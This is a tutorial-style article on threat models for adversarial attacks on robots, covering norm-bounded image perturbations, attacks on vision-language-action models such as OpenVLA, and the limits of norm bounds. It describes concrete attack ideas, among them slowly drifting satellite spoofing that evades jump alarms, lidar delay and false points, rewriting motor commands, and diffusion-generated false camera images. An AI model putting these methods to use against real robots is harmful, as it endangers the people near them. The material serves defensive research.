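# Threat models for attacks on robots and autonomous systems beyond small norm-bounded perturbations

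## The robot's control loop, adversarial inputs and the parts of a threat model

An adversarial attack on a robot is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave by interfering with its sensors, its instructions or its motor commands. Research on these attacks draws on computer security and on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Studying an attack or building a defence against one requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change, and what counts as success.

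Much of the research on adversarial inputs since 2013 has used a single threat model. The attacker receives an input, usually a photograph, and may change it only by less than a fixed amount. Researchers measure the change with a norm, a mathematical measure of size, and call it a norm-bounded perturbation. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, programs that take in one picture and give back one label. Robots, however, have many kinds of sensors and act over time, and strangers can walk up to them. Judging whether the limit suits a given robot requires knowing how the robot works, where the limit came from, and what else a threat model has to state.

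### Once round the control loop

A delivery robot that carries parcels along a pavement might have a camera, a lidar (which measures distances by timing reflected laser light), an inertial sensor (which measures acceleration and rotation) and a receiver for satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes GPS). The sensors turn physical signals into numbers, which software combines into an estimated state: roughly where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what is around it. A policy is any rule that maps this estimate to a command. If a pedestrian steps out three metres ahead, the robot's policy might output "slow to 0.3 metres per second and bear left". The actuators (here the motors and the steering) carry out the command, the robot moves, and the next sensor readings come from a slightly different place.

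A robot operates in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it senses next. If one false reading makes a delivery robot drift ten centimetres to the left, it takes its next picture from there, whereas a classifier that mislabels a photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how such errors spread from a misclassified object to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. That does happen, but the next accurate reading may also bring the robot back on course, so a wrong label in one frame is weak evidence that the robot will crash.

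The control loop is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$ and the robot takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the robot receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step (say, +10 for a delivered parcel and −100 for a collision). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The robot doesn't have access to $s_t$ itself, so its policy $\pi$ picks an action from the sensor readings, called the observation $o_t$, with $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$. Strictly speaking, this makes the process *partially observable*, and a good policy also uses earlier observations.

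In reinforcement learning, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it, an agent interacts with an environment and learns the policy that maximises its reward. The notation applies equally well to a robot whose engineers wrote the policy by hand.

The symbols help distinguish different ways of fooling a robot. Someone who transmits a false satellite signal changes $o_t$ without immediately changing the robot's position. Someone who drags a bin across the pavement changes $s_t$, and the sensors correctly detect the bin. Malicious software between the computer and the motors changes $a_t$. The attacker also has an objective, which need not be the negative of the robot's reward. For example, a thief who wants the parcel delivered intact to the wrong door would not want the robot to crash.

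### An arm driven by a vision-language-action model

The second running example is a robot arm on a table, with a camera above it. A user types "put the red cup in the bowl", and one neural network does most of what the delivery robot splits between several programs. This network is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. Developers typically train VLAs on recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs images and action sequences with an instruction (*LA4VLA*, 2026).

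*MANGO* (2026), a paper on the automatic testing of these models, sets out the loop formally. At each control step the observation is

$$o_t = [I_1^t, \dots, I_n^t, \ell_t, \theta_t],$$

that is, $n$ camera images, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the arm's own readings of its position $\theta_t$. The model returns an "action chunk" of $h$ actions in a row, and conventional control software works out the joint movements. If the arm carries out the whole chunk before the model receives a new image, one corrupted image governs $h$ steps.

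OpenVLA, a widely used example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). A visual encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, a small projector converts those into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model produces the motor command. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes the model's inputs and outputs, which matter for an attack. At each step the model receives one colour image and the instruction, with no earlier frames. Each number in the motor command falls into one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, and the language model emits the bin as though it were a word.

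So OpenVLA is, in effect, a classifier that chooses among 256 labels for each number in the command, and attacks from image classification carry over to it with little change. The bins also limit the damage somewhat, because an attacker who controls only the input cannot make the model output a number outside the bins' range, though a long series of permitted movements can still sweep a cup off a table. Some other VLAs, such as π0, produce continuous actions instead, as *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) notes.

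### Adversarial examples and the norm limit

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$ of their choice, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

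Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate numerical method, which succeeded on every image they tried. They got the network AlexNet to label every picture in one set an ostrich, with an average distortion of 0.0065. Random noise was far less effective, which shows that the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hard for people to read, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

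Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a tiny perturbation does not normally change what a picture shows, so if the label flips, the network must be wrong, and nobody has to look at the altered picture to check. Keeping the change small was also meant to ensure that a person comparing the two pictures would not notice the difference. Preserving what the picture shows and avoiding notice are separate requirements, and a robot's threat model may need one without the other.

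*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for why such small changes work. Part of a network computes roughly a weighted sum, $w^\top x$. If the attacker changes every input number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With an average weight size of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, each change adds only 0.00007 on average, but together they add about 10.5 to the sum.

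The same reasoning gives a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and $y$ the correct label. The method computes how the loss responds to each input number and moves every one of them by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

From the start, the right limit on a perturbation depended on the sensor and the data. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no reason to react to smaller changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, with a limit of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of such an image. For handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white, they used 0.25, on the grounds that people can still read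 the result.

Later work settled on a standard form, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, traced through more than fifty papers. The attacker receives an input at random and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y).$$

In words: find the change that makes the model most wrong, among all changes whose norm stays within $\epsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender into the same formula. The defender chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the worst case as mild as possible,

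$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes. To approximate the inner maximum they repeated small gradient-sign steps and pulled the result back inside $S$ after each one. Networks that trained on the resulting images kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits, and 46% on small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks in the tests. Any guarantee of this kind covers $S$ and nothing outside it. Mądry and colleagues chose $S$ to capture whether two images look alike, and called better measures of likeness an important direction for future work.

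Three norms do most of the work in this literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them all. L0 counts how many numbers changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up and take the root. L-infinity is the largest single change. Take an "image" of only three numbers, (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and alter it in three ways:

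| Change | Result | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +0.03, −0.04) | (0.50, 0.23, 0.86) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (+0.04, +0.04, +0.04) | (0.54, 0.24, 0.94) | 3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| (+0.40, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.20, 0.90) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.05 permits the first two changes and forbids the third, while an L0 limit of 1 permits only the third. A printed sticker resembles the last row because it changes a few pixels by a lot. Carlini and Wagner used these norms as reasonable approximations of human perception but warned that none measures it perfectly.

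Researchers soon extended these limits from classifiers to policies. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied the gradient-sign method to $o_t$ under L-infinity, L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) limits, scaled to allow comparable amounts of change. The definition is still in common use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with two pictures that look identical to the human eye. Objections to the definition are nearly as old, and Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the standard rules match few real attackers.

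### The six parts of a threat model

A norm limit specifies only part of a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, partly because without these nobody can say what experiment would refute a defence's claims. For a robot, it helps to divide capabilities into access, permitted changes and a stealth requirement, and to state the success measure separately from the goal, which gives six parts in total.

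The first part of a threat model is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. NIST classifies goals by whether the attacker wants to compromise availability (the delivery robot stops), integrity (it goes to the wrong door) or privacy (someone obtains its camera footage).

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with access to the attacked model's internals, to black-box, without it. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Security engineers normally follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets if they are easy to replace and cannot be extracted by querying the system.

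For the tabletop arm, the white-box assumption may be accurate. OpenVLA's weights are public, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that numerous later projects build on it. If a company trains the model further and keeps the new weights private, it faces a grey-box attacker, who has the parent model but can't be sure that an attack on it will transfer to the new one. Transfer rates vary. In the 2013 experiments, adversarial digits made for one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 20.3%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, already larger than the adversarial changes, fooled neither network, and at 0.3 it fooled each no more than 5% of the time.

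Access means where, when and for how long the attacker can interfere. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker knows from what the attacker can alter. For example, a student may have every parameter of the robot arm's model but no way to enter the room. NIST lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI, including control of training data, source code and inputs at the time of use. Control of inputs is too coarse a category for a robot, because it covers everything a passer-by could do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds persistence and physical proximity.

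Permitted changes are what the attacker may do once they have access, within a budget. The budget may be a norm, an area, a duration, a transmitting power or an amount of money. The stealth requirement specifies who or what must not notice the attack. Norm limits combine these two parts because they use the size of a change as a proxy for how noticeable it is.

The success measure is usually an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack meets its stated goal. A trial can be one camera frame, one model output or one complete task, so researchers must say which they used when they report the rate. A completed threat model for the two robots could read as follows.

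| Part | Delivery robot | Tabletop arm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The parcel arrives at a door of the attacker's choice | The arm knocks the cup off the table |
| Knowledge | Black-box: the robot's make, nothing about its software | White-box: the arm runs public weights |
| Access | Within radio range for ten minutes, no contact | Can leave objects on the table before the task starts |
| Permitted changes | False satellite signals only | One printed card, at most 10 cm by 10 cm |
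| Stealth requirement | The robot's fault alarm stays silent | The user sees nothing worth removing |
| Success measure | Share of trips that end at the chosen door | Share of tasks in which the cup falls |

A success rate for the first column could not be compared with one for the second, even if both were 60%. *Physical AI* makes the general point that such rates mean something only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared across different ones. People who test defences must also keep to the stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack under another norm as a break, even if the finding is useful. By that rule, if a delivery robot's camera software is claimed to withstand every L-infinity change up to 0.03 and does so, the claim holds even when a false satellite signal leads the robot to the wrong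 street.

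## Checking whether a norm bound fits each sensor and each command

Using a norm bound means assuming that an attacker can alter the numbers in a reading, but only by a limited amount. How plausible this is depends on what the numbers measure. A change of 0.05 is faint in a pixel scaled from 0 to 1, but 0.05 radians at a joint can move the tip of a robot arm several centimetres, and 0.05 degrees of latitude is more than five kilometres. Anyone who uses a norm bound in a robot's threat model therefore has to check it separately for the camera, the lidar, the inertial sensor, the satellite receiver, the joints and the motors.

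### From altered images to altered observations

Researchers extended the norm bound from images to policies by using video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* tested agents that play four Atari games from the screen. Each agent received the last four frames in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. A game frame has no correct label, so the researchers treated the agent's preferred action as the label and looked for changes to the input that made that action less likely. When each number could change by at most 0.001, the attack often cut the score by half or more.

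Saving the altered frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase a change that small. The attacker must be able to write to the policy's input after the software has converted and rescaled it, as the paper assumed. A person standing in front of a robot's camera could not carry out this attack.

An L1 limit produced a very different attack. It allowed the same total change, 28,224 × 0.001 or about 28, but the attacker could concentrate it on any pixels, which is enough to turn 28 of them from black to white. In Pong, the most effective attack under this limit drew a second ball below the real one. For a given $\epsilon$, the L1 attacks did the most damage, and in most cases they worked almost as well on agents trained with a different algorithm. A false ball is easy to notice, but drawing one is closer to what someone could do to a robot by placing an object in its way.

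Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the idea a general mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary $\nu$ replaces the state $s$ that the robot would have observed with a false state $\nu(s)$, which must lie in a permitted set $B(s)$. In their experiments this was a norm ball, the set of all points within a fixed distance of $s$:

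$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The robot chooses its action based on the false state, $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state depends on the true one, $s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a)$. For example, a car can crash into a wall because its GPS position is slightly wrong.

The definition does not require $B(s)$ to be a norm ball. Zhang and colleagues say it is usually a set of neighbouring states, such as those within a sensor's measurement error. They restrict the attacker because one who could show the robot anything can make the problem trivial.

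The theory turns out to be awkward. In one example with three states, an adversary that mixes up the observed states reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because it ignores what it observes. In some problems no policy based on the current observation alone is best in every state. What Zhang and colleagues could prove is a limit on the damage. The loss in value is at most

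$$\alpha \, \max_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|.$$

Here $D_{TV}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the false state changes the robot's action probabilities, $R$ is the reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward in absolute value. Total discounted reward is always between −100 and 100 times that reward, so the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward. The formula is therefore informative only if no permitted false state shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1%.

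It was more useful as a training target. Zhang and colleagues penalised policies whose actions change a lot within $B(s)$. On a simulated humanoid with $\epsilon = 0.075$, the strongest attack cut an ordinary agent's average reward from 5,271 to 884, while the average reward of one agent trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. The gain was smaller on a one-legged hopper, where the penalty raised the reward under the strongest attack from 734 to at most 1,403.

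A norm bound on observations covers only false sensor readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" for a different problem, in which the observations are accurate but the environment responds to the robot's actions in the worst way the model allows. That problem is the relevant one for a delivery robot on an icy pavement. A policy that withstands false readings may fail in such an environment, and the reverse is also possible. Neither model covers malicious software that rewrites the motor commands.

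Norm-bounded attacks on observations remain common. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists changes to observations among the most studied attacks in its field. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites earlier results in which changes of up to 16/255 per pixel reduced OpenVLA's success on a set of simulated tasks from 95% to under 5%. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked controllers knowing only 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour. Their attack caused more safety violations than any other attack with the same access to the controller in 12 of 15 test conditions. Their attacker knows very little, but can read every observation as it arrives and alter every number in it before the controller acts. Most people who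 could do that could also make larger changes.

### Five kinds of constraint on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues started from the attackers, asking whether an attacker must work from a given input or can choose one, and what a person must still see in the result. This gave them five cases, and they looked for a real system that fits each. The robot cases in the last column are illustrations.

| Constraint | What the attacker may do | Their example | A possible robot case |
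|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found | Altering video that an operator compares with a clean copy |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input freely, if it still shows the same thing | A pirated boxing match that must slip past a copyright filter and stay watchable | Defacing a door number that residents must still be able to read |
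| Non-suspicious input | Present anything that looks real | A disguise that passes a face-recognition camera and the guards | Leaving a printed card on the arm's table |
| Content-constrained input | Present anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware | A parcel label that must still pass the depot's scanner |
| Unconstrained input | Present anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Sending false satellite signals to a robot that nobody is watching |

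Their main finding was that they could not find a product or service whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, because they can deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change will try a visible one or start from a different input.

Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example concerns stop signs. Many papers had justified studying small perturbations by describing an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

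I take this to be a strong argument against the norm limit and a weaker one against stickers.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety sometimes helps an attacker. A flattened sign draws a repair crew within days, whereas a few stickers may stay up for months. A failed search in 2018 doesn't prove that there are no cases where an attacker must stay invisible, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a robot's attacker must.

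The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an input that the system gets wrong by itself. If a delivery robot misreads one door number in a thousand, a thief can look for such a door. Many defences against small perturbations raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that errors also differ in how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers will be present. One defence that the paper discusses would break even if attackers were present 7.1% of the time.

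### Norms and human perception

Even when a person must not notice the change, a norm is a poor way to express that requirement. Suppose a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is black on the left and white on the right. One attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255, or 8 levels out of 255, which is a common limit in image research. Another moves the edge sideways by one pixel, which changes a single column by the full 255 levels, far beyond that limit.

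| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number changes by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| The edge moves by one pixel | 672 | 25.9 | 1 |

Few people would notice the moved edge, yet it is twice as large in L2 and 32 times as large in L-infinity. A slightly loose camera mount could cause it. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see with a perturbation of small norm.

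Norms also tracked perception badly in experiments with human viewers. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) cautions against using them to define a small change. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and half of those did so because other papers had. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found norms unsuitable. It recommends established measures of image quality instead, but the first paper warns against several alternatives too, including structural similarity and comparisons based on the internal values of neural networks. So a paper that replaces a norm with one of these measures hasn't necessarily shown that people would miss the attack.

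Researchers disagree on what counts as visible. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* calls a change of 16/255 imperceptible. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a driving scene changed by up to 15/255 and describes the noise as easy to recognise. Both may be right about their own images, since noise is easier to see on a plain road than on a cluttered table.

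### What a limit of 0.05 allows

Outside image research, a norm bound can't be justified by the limits of human eyesight. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) observes that the bound then serves as a limit on the attacker's capabilities, and that researchers usually have to justify that limit from the field in question. For a robot, the justification starts with the units of each sensor reading and command. The examples below apply the same limit to several readings and one command.

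| Reading or command | What a limit of 0.05 allows |
|---|---|
| Pixel brightness, from 0 to 1 | 12 grey levels out of 255 |
| Lidar point, in metres | 5 cm |
| Acceleration, in m/s² | 2.5 m of position error after 10 seconds, if constant and uncorrected |
| Turning rate, in rad/s | 29 degrees of heading error after 10 seconds, if constant and uncorrected |
| GNSS latitude, in degrees | About 5.6 km |
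| GNSS position, in metres | 5 cm, less than an ordinary receiver's own error |
| Joint angle, in radians | 2.9 degrees, or 3.5 cm at the tip of a 0.7 m arm |
| Joint angle, in degrees | 0.6 mm at the tip of the same arm |
| Speed command, in m/s | 3 m of extra travel in a minute |

An attacker has to get between the camera and the policy to change every pixel of a camera image independently. Li and colleagues list one such attack, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. This attacker could replace the whole frame, so only the risk of discovery would limit them to changing each pixel by a few grey levels. If a remote operator watches the delivery robot's video, they might notice a larger change. The user of the tabletop arm, however, looks at the table and probably never sees the video, so they would notice a strange object beside the cup but not a bizarre image.

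Lidar raises a more basic problem, because a scan is a list of points whose length can change. If an attacker adds 60 points in the shape of a pedestrian, the original and altered lists have different lengths, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Engineers can get round this by storing one distance per laser beam. Suppose a scan has 30,000 beams, and 60 that should measure 20 metres to a wall measure 5 metres instead. The L2 change is 116 metres, against 8.7 metres if every beam is wrong by 5 cm. Yet someone with a laser aimed at the sensor might manage the false pedestrian, and could hardly adjust all 30,000 beams by separate small amounts. The norm also fails to capture timing. Li and colleagues report an attack that delayed lidar data by a single frame and cut a standard accuracy score for 3D object detection by 88.5%, although every distance in the delayed scan was genuine. A camera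 could contradict a false pedestrian, unless the attacker has prepared an object that fools both sensors.

With an inertial sensor, the duration and direction of an error matter more than its size. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² produces a position error of 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute, if nothing corrects it. If the error switches sign with every reading, a hundred times a second, it moves the estimated position by only a few millimetres in ten seconds, even though its L-infinity norm is the same at every step. Researchers have produced false readings with sound at the sensor's resonant frequencies, and the physics of the sensor limits those errors more than any chosen $\epsilon$ does. Another sensor is the most likely way to detect the error, such as a wheel encoder that shows the robot standing still.

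A false satellite signal has no size limit, since it can place the robot in the next street or in another country. The attacker is limited only by the robot's own checks. If an alarm sounds when the position jumps by more than a metre in one second, a false position that drifts by 10 cm a second never triggers it and is 60 metres off after ten minutes. A useful threat model for this attack would limit how fast the false position drifts and how much it disagrees with the other sensors. Li and colleagues describe defences that look for implausible motion or compare street-level pictures with satellite maps, and either might catch a drift that the jump alarm misses.

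A small norm bound seems more natural for joint angles, because encoders (the sensors that measure the angles) do have small errors, but errors within the same bound can move the arm's tip by very different amounts. If the 0.7 metre arm is stretched out straight, with its elbow 0.4 metres and its wrist 0.1 metres from the tip, an error of 0.05 radians moves the tip by 3.5 cm if it occurs at the shoulder, by 0.5 cm if it occurs at the wrist, and by 6 cm if all three joints err in the same direction. The L-infinity norm is 0.05 in all three cases. To falsify these readings, an attacker would need access to the wiring or the robot's internal network, and with that access could usually report any angle.

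Motor commands usually do have limits, but these set a fixed range of speeds, not a small ball around the correct command. For example, a motor controller may cap the delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second whatever the software requests. If the policy requests 0.3 metres per second because a pedestrian is close, an attacker who can rewrite the command can add 1.2. Limits on how fast commands may change restrict the attacker further. A monitor that compares the policy's request with the robot's motion could detect the difference, provided that the attacker can't also alter the monitor's copy of the request.

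### What normalisation repairs

Many researchers rescale the readings before they apply a norm, usually by subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. A limit of 0.05 then means 5% of a standard deviation for every reading, whether angles are in degrees or radians. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, the limit allows 0.02 radians, or 1.4 cm at the end of the 0.7 metre arm.

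Scaling the limit by each variable's standard deviation fixes the units, but it doesn't tie the limit to what an attacker can do, because the standard deviation depends on where the robot has been. Suppose a delivery robot's position along its route has a standard deviation of 500 metres, and its speed has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres per second. A limit of 0.05 standard deviations allows a position error of 25 metres, enough to put the robot on the wrong side of a wide street, but a speed error of only 2 cm per second. If the robot moves to a shorter route, the permitted position error shrinks even though the attacker's capabilities are the same.

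Published budgets vary so much in size and units that readers cannot tell from $\epsilon$ alone which robot faced the stronger attacker. Zhang and colleagues applied the norm to normalised states in their simulated robot tasks and used limits from 0.05 for a two-legged walker to 1.5 for a reaching arm. Fan and colleagues set their limits in raw units, before any normalisation inside the controller, and used 0.05 to 0.20 for most tasks but 0.003 to 0.007 for a driving simulator.

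Some of the variation in $\epsilon$ comes from choosing it to suit training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the effects of false observations compound as the robot moves. Attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak add little robustness. Balancing these risks is a sensible way to choose $\epsilon$ for training, but it doesn't show whether a real attacker would stay within that bound.

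### Attacks outside the norm ball

Policies can fail under ordinary changes that exceed a norm bound. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, shifted, rotated, blurred and brightened the frames that Atari agents received. In JamesBond, a one-pixel shift reduced the agent's average score to 70, compared with 285 under an optimised attack. In Pong, a shift of one or two pixels in each direction gave the worst possible score of −21, compared with −20.8 under the optimised attack. The shifts require no knowledge of the agent, unlike the optimised attack, which needs access to the agent's network. Agents trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more fragile than ordinarily trained agents under several of these changes.

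Sun and colleagues doubt that such shifts and rotations make good attacks, because people can see them or defences can remove them. They also argue that some agents had looked robust mainly because norm-bounded attacks couldn't change what the image showed. In their driving scene, noise of up to 15/255 leaves the pedestrians where they were, and a defence that has learned what normal scenes look like can remove the noise and recover the true scene.

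Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a program that generates images, to give the agent a false but believable picture. One version deletes the pedestrians from a crosswalk. Another shows the car already past it. Sun and colleagues replaced the norm limit with several requirements:

- The false image must be realistic, meaning close to some state that the robot could actually reach.
- It must follow plausibly from what the agent has already observed.
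- If the agent has some other knowledge of the true state, the images must also stay fairly close to it.

SHIFT cut the agents' total reward by more than 50% in various simulated environments and beat every defence tested. Its threat model still counts an image as realistic only if an L2 distance is below a threshold, but it measures that distance to the nearest possible scene rather than to the true one. An image without pedestrians can therefore be realistic even if it is far from the true scene.

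SHIFT improves stealth but does not reduce the access an attacker needs. Its attacker observes the true state in real time, knows the policy and its defences, and replaces the camera image at every step. For the delivery robot, that means a compromised computer, and an attacker who controls it may find it simpler to rewrite the motor commands. Sun and colleagues also support their claim of stealth partly with structural similarity and a comparison based on neural networks, the kinds of measure that *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* warned about. A norm limit may not do much to hide an attack from an automatic detector either. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* notes that agents can detect minimum-norm attacks because the observations stop matching the agents' own actions.

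### The case for norm bounds

Norm bounds are easy to compute with. To enforce an L-infinity limit, a program only has to clip each number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Nobody can check SHIFT's realism requirement so directly, because there is no full list of the scenes a robot could encounter, so Sun and colleagues had to approximate the requirement with a second neural network. If such an attack fails, the policy may be robust, or the image generator may be poor.

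An exact limit also makes it possible to prove that no change within $\epsilon$ could alter an agent's action, which is the sort of guarantee that certified defences offer. Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions for which they could prove this. An agent can still do well under attack without the guarantee, as one of their Pong agents kept a perfect score although they could certify none of its actions.

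A proven limit can still be too loose to help. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* derives a limit on how capable and robust a VLA can be at once, for any perturbation that the attacker adds to the input. On current models the limit exceeds the measured values by about 1,000 nats, a unit of information. A command of seven numbers with 256 options each carries at most 39 nats, so capability and robustness can't total more than 78 nats anyway, and the limit rules nothing out.

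The choice of norm can also determine whether a perturbation changes the correct answer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a handwritten 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2, although one pixel differs by 0.996. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 on an image of 28 by 28 pixels permits changes of up to 8.4 in L2 but still can't turn that 7 into that 9. Researchers can therefore test changes that are large in L2 and keep the original label. Similarly, if a cup is 20 cm from the edge of a table, a 1 cm error in its measured position doesn't change which way a robot's arm should reach.

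Shared limits also make results easier to compare. In *Position*, a paper about security research on language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call resistance to attacks within a norm ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They argue that progress became harder to measure once researchers moved to attackers with no clear limits. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares attacks under one protocol and publishes a leaderboard. The paper also warns that evaluations of attacks are often flawed, so a common limit doesn't by itself make two numbers comparable.

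The best argument for using norm-bounded tests on robots is that failing one reveals a weakness. If OpenVLA's performance drops from 95% to under 5% when no pixel changes by more than 16 levels, nobody should trust it against someone who can alter the same pixels without limit. Passing is much weaker evidence of security. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, by Mądry and colleagues, and reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only unimportant background pixels by any amount. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six tries. Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. So far it mostly hasn't, and Rando and colleagues consider even the toy problem largely unsolved.

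### A short test

A norm bound belongs in a robot's threat model if its author can answer four questions.

1. Can the attacker change these numbers individually, at the point in the software where the bound applies?
2. What keeps the change below $\epsilon$? A sensor's rated error, an alarm threshold or a person watching the video would do. Another paper's choice of $\epsilon$ would not.
3. What does $\epsilon$ mean in physical units for each reading, and how long may the error last?
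4. Could the same attacker reach the same goal more cheaply by ignoring the bound?

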